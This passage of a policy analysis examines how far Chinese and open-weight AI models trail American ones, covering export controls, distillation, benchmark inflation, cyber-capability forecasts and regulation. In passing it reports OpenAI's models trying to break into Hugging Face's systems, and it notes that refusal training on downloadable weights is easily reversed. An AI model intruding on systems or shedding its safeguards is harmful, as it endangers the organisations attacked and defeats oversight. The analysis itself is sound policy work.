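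The remaining position is that the American lead is so large that selling chips to China is safe. Nobody prominent seems to argue this about models. The closest argument is about chips, and came in July 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 on the grounds that it was only Nvidia's fourth-best product. The argument about models is probably missing because those who want to sell chips usually say China will manage without them, and a large American lead would suggest that China needs them.

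People use the same estimate to argue for opposite policies, so they must disagree mostly about other things, such as what the controls are for and whether Washington can enforce them.

### Arguments that do not depend on the lag

RAND predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and supported the controls anyway. In its view the American advantage is total compute. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so a country with much less can still train a few competitive ones. It cannot train as many at once, run as many experiments or serve as many users. RAND compares AI systems to employees, and reckons that with roughly ten times the compute, the United States could put ten times as many of them to work. (Its own shares of 77% and 12% imply a smaller multiple.)

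On this view, benchmark parity would not be evidence against the controls, and an eight-month lag would be at most weak evidence for them. The argument depends on whether the controls keep China's total compute low, so the TSMC dies weaken it more than R1 does. RAND also expected the controls to have more effect as training runs grew. China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and using them would take more energy and engineering work.

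In his essay, Amodei agrees that one good Chinese model does not refute the controls. He judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He wanted the controls to stop China from getting that many chips. Unlike RAND, Amodei cares about the lag, because he wants democracies to be well ahead when such systems arrive. His argument therefore implies that the lag should grow as training needs more chips. On Anthropic's own figures, it had not grown by July 2026, when Chhabra put it at six to nine months. Anthropic can blame distillation, but chip controls alone have not produced the lead that Amodei wanted.

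Critics of the controls also have arguments that do not depend on the lag. Brookings argued in January 2025 that the controls might speed up China's progress. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei money for research and programmers a reason to write software for its chips. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes a podcast interview in which Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had already cornered the home market by the time H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August.

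The lost sales are real, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and now expects no such revenue. The claim about Chinese chipmaking is harder to assess. Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, so permission to buy did not end the drive for self-sufficiency. Critics can reply that years of controls had created that drive. However, Chinese chipmakers could win the home market and still not supply enough chips. RAND put Huawei's best chips about four years behind the state of the art, and those chips relied on dies from TSMC. Controls on chipmaking equipment may limit Huawei's output regardless of how much money it has.

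### The rules in December 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. It reversed the H20 decision in July. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications to sell the more powerful H200 to China case by case, with a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States. It has approved ten Chinese buyers. On 17 November, according to AsiaOne, Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping these chips but gave no reason. The department does not allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful still, to China.

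A new rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and it formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

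Compute counts as significant above a threshold equal to about 750 H100s. That is low, at little more than a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. A company just below the threshold would need about five months to repeat that training run. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together.

Congress may go further. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal reports:

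- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips or monitor inventories.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

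Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). None of the three measures was law by 5 December. In an AEI essay, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, wants the chip measures left out of the defense bill because he thinks they would harm the American chip industry.

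### Delayed releases, and how to tell the explanations apart

Within days of the new rule, insiders reported delays at Chinese companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and now hopes for the end of the year, but the restrictions could push it into 2027. Cornelißen writes that if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, the time between its leading models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 would not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

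This is some of the best evidence that compute holds Chinese developers back, but it is thin because it comes from anonymous insiders and is mostly about what might happen. The rule also cannot explain why GLM-5.5 was already late, a delay The News International attributes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks on distillation. Those blocks may not stay effective, since Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

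Held-out benchmarks could help to separate the explanations over the next year. If the new rule and the blocks on distillation both hold, each explanation for the small lag predicts something different:

| What kept the lag small | Lag on public tests | Lag on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | grows | grows, mostly for companies that rented |
| Distillation that passed on general ability | grows | grows, mostly for companies that distilled |
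| Distillation that mainly raised scores | grows | changes little |
| Stockpiled or smuggled chips | changes little at first | changes little at first |
| Better algorithms | changes little | changes little |

The two restrictions arrived almost together, so comparing companies would separate their effects better than averaging across all Chinese models. If a company that rented chips abroad but distilled little falls behind on held-out tests, the likely reason is reduced access to compute, while reduced distillation is the likely reason if a company with plenty of chips in China falls behind after losing access to Claude. Moonshot both rented chips abroad and distilled, so its results will be the hardest to interpret. The comparison also requires the same tests throughout, whereas CAISI changed its tests between evaluating V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Models trained entirely under the new rule will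 not appear until 2027.

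## What the lag means for estimates of AI risk

Forecasters also use the lag to predict when dangerous capabilities will spread. If open-weight models trail closed ones by N months, anyone will be able to download a dangerous capability about N months after it first appears in a closed American model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this interval "a preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Defenders with access to the closed model can use the time to fix weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent model.

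Inflated scores make the lag look shorter than it is. For defenders, underestimating the lag is safer than overestimating it. Those who prepare for a dangerous open model in four months and get one in nine have only hurried more than they needed to, but if they overestimate the lag, the model arrives before their defences are ready.

### Predicting an open equivalent of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its ability to find software vulnerabilities started a debate in Washington about restricting access to such models. Predicting when an open model will match it requires the forward-looking lag. Adding Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the ECI (4.4 to 5.3 months) to the announcement date would give a match by mid-September, but K3 had only caught up with weaker models. scaling01 instead extended the trends in Chinese ECI scores until they reached 161,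 the estimated score of Mythos Preview:

| Trend | Date of match | Months after announcement | 90% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7–14.4 |

These intervals are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic published only a score on its own version of the index, and scaling01's conversion of that score has a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year, so with that uncertainty alone, it would match Mythos Preview 6 to 13 months after the announcement.

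Moonshot may have matched Mythos Preview earlier than all three of the forecast's central estimates. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, is almost as capable as Mythos Preview, with an ECI score of 160. Raschka's figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro above Fable 5 on the Progress Index when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement. But this comparison uses Fable 5 as a stand-in for Mythos Preview, and a different index from the forecast. If public tests overstate K3.1 Pro's capability, as they did for earlier Chinese models, Moonshot may not have matched Mythos Preview yet.

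### Why the general lag misleads about hacking

CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall when the model came out in June 2026, but found it similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. An official who used the six-month lag to plan cyber defences would have expected an open model to match Opus 4.6's hacking ability in August, two months after GLM-5.2 did.

AISI reached a similar result with its own tests. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI therefore estimates that open models are four to seven months behind in cyber, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The longer tasks are closer to real attacks, but AISI has fewer of them and treats them as weaker evidence. It also warns that its estimate does not predict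 when open models will match the jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

General scores, by contrast, overstated Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. K3 was close to the best American models on several public rankings, but far behind them in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table adds more exact percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

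| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network attack, completed runs out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 (best two) |

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the scores measure what those models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. The simulated network also had no active defenders, which made it easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

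The Decoder suggests distillation explains K3's weakness in cyber. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trains on Claude's answers would pick up Claude's general coding ability but little of its hacking ability. That explanation fits K3 but not GLM-5.2, which did better in cyber than overall even though Anthropic suspects Z.ai of distillation too. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai published cyber scores for these models, so a forecaster relying on the developers' own benchmarks would have had no warning of either result.

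### Absolute level and rank

Once a model can do serious damage, its rank among other models matters much less than what it can do. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Yet in a controlled test that month, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). A better closed model protects people from such attacks only if someone has already used it to fix the same weaknesses and users have installed the fixes.

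A low success rate can also understate the risk, because an attacker can try again. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten runs. If its true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). However, ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and in a real network failed attempts might alert the defenders.

Crossing a threshold may still cause less harm than people expect. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that little had visibly changed in the month or more since Z.ai released its weights. He concluded that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A run of critical vulnerabilities and large hacks followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but wrote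 that he was "nervous about it". His strongest point is that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. But the lack of visible change after a month or so is weak evidence for his view, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and the later hacks are weak evidence against it, since they need not have involved open models.

If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, open models matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability in about five months. Forecasters had expected it to take longer. In July, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Chen and LaMattina in *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race* that it would take another nine months to a year. But counting back Lee and Barry's estimate of six to seven months from their article gives mid-March to mid-April, so GLM-5.3 may have matched either Mythos Preview or the models just before it.

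### Safeguards on downloadable models

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model. None of this works once people run the weights on their own computers. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Some of these models refuse little even with their safeguards intact. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but none of the ten practical hacking tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the hacking tasks in the joint UK–US test. Even good results on these tests would show only how hard a model is to misuse through prompts alone, while its safeguards are still in place.

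A government also cannot recall a released model if it later finds that N was shorter than it thought. The best argument for accepting this risk is that defenders benefit from open models too. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same tools can stop many more attacks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this argument overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His objection is strongest for organisations with few security staff, which may be unable to use any model well.

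### How much capability a month represents

The same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when the leading models are improving faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a model six months behind Anthropic's best lacks progress that used to take a year.

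METR's estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. If so, benchmark inflation, at American companies as well as Chinese ones, also distorts estimates of how fast AI is improving.

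In cyber, AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of this length's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. A six-month lag means that the leader can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower can if the doubling time is 8 months, and 2.4 times as long if it is 4.7 months. The fall in AISI's estimated cyber lag, from 6–10 months to 4–7, may therefore not mean that the capability gap has shrunk. thezvi makes this point about K3, which he thought was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, though "the months are denser now".

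The difference between the two lags also grows when the leader speeds up and the follower does not. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November. That is 13 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview. At the pace scaling01 measured in July, Moonshot would need 11 months to gain those 13 points, whereas the American frontier gained them in seven.

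For defenders, calendar months are still the right unit for the lag, because hospitals and software companies don't install fixes faster when AI research speeds up. The capability gap is more informative about the size of the US advantage.

### Whether a thin lead rules out regulation

The day after K3's release, David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, cited the model's Arena ranking and complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with proposals such as federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The heads of AI companies also say they cannot slow down because China would catch up.

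The argument against regulation has three premises:

1. Chinese models are close behind American ones.
2. Regulation would use up much of the American lead.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms that regulation prevents.

Benchmark inflation affects the first two. The White House already runs a voluntary 30-day review of new models. According to thezvi, Moonshot did not submit K3 for it. A 30-day delay would use up two-thirds of the American lead if that lead were the month and a half that the Intelligence Index suggested for K3, but only about a tenth if it is 8 to 10 months, as private tests suggest. Even a tenth overstates the loss, because a company can work on its next model while the government reviews the last one.

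A pause in development would reduce the American lead more. If American companies stopped entirely and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese companies would reach the current American level after the forward-looking lag, probably within a year on scaling01's trends. They might take longer, since they would have no new American models to distil or imitate. American companies would probably keep their lead through a short pause, but they would lose it in a pause of several years unless China joined.

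The third premise depends on how dangerous unregulated models are and on what China would do with a lead, so the lag does not settle it. The lag does affect how much regulation can achieve. American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, so blocking a dangerous American model delays misuse only until an open equivalent appears. If N is small, the delay does little good. This is a better argument for Sacks's conclusion than the race is, though it does not apply to accidents with American models. Neaher accepts that access limits will fail against foreign attackers, but concludes that governments should spend more on finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

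The lag can also be used to argue for regulation rather than leaving safety to each company. If Chinese models are 8 to 10 months behind, American companies could spend several of those months on safety work and still be ahead. But no single company has that much time. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol only 30 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, so a company that paused alone could fall behind an American competitor within weeks. A rule that bound all American companies would remove that problem.

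Others reply that the perceived lead drives the race, rather than the actual one. thezvi writes that claims of Chinese parity have repeatedly persuaded people in Washington and changed policy. He compares them to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians feared a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. The timing of the reaction to K3 supports him, since Sacks posted his warning on 17 July and the joint UK–US assessment, which showed how far K3 trailed in cyber, came out on 23 July. More accurate tests could slow the race only if officials waited for the results. Even then they might not, since Anthropic already thinks the United States is months ahead and still wants it to extend that lead.
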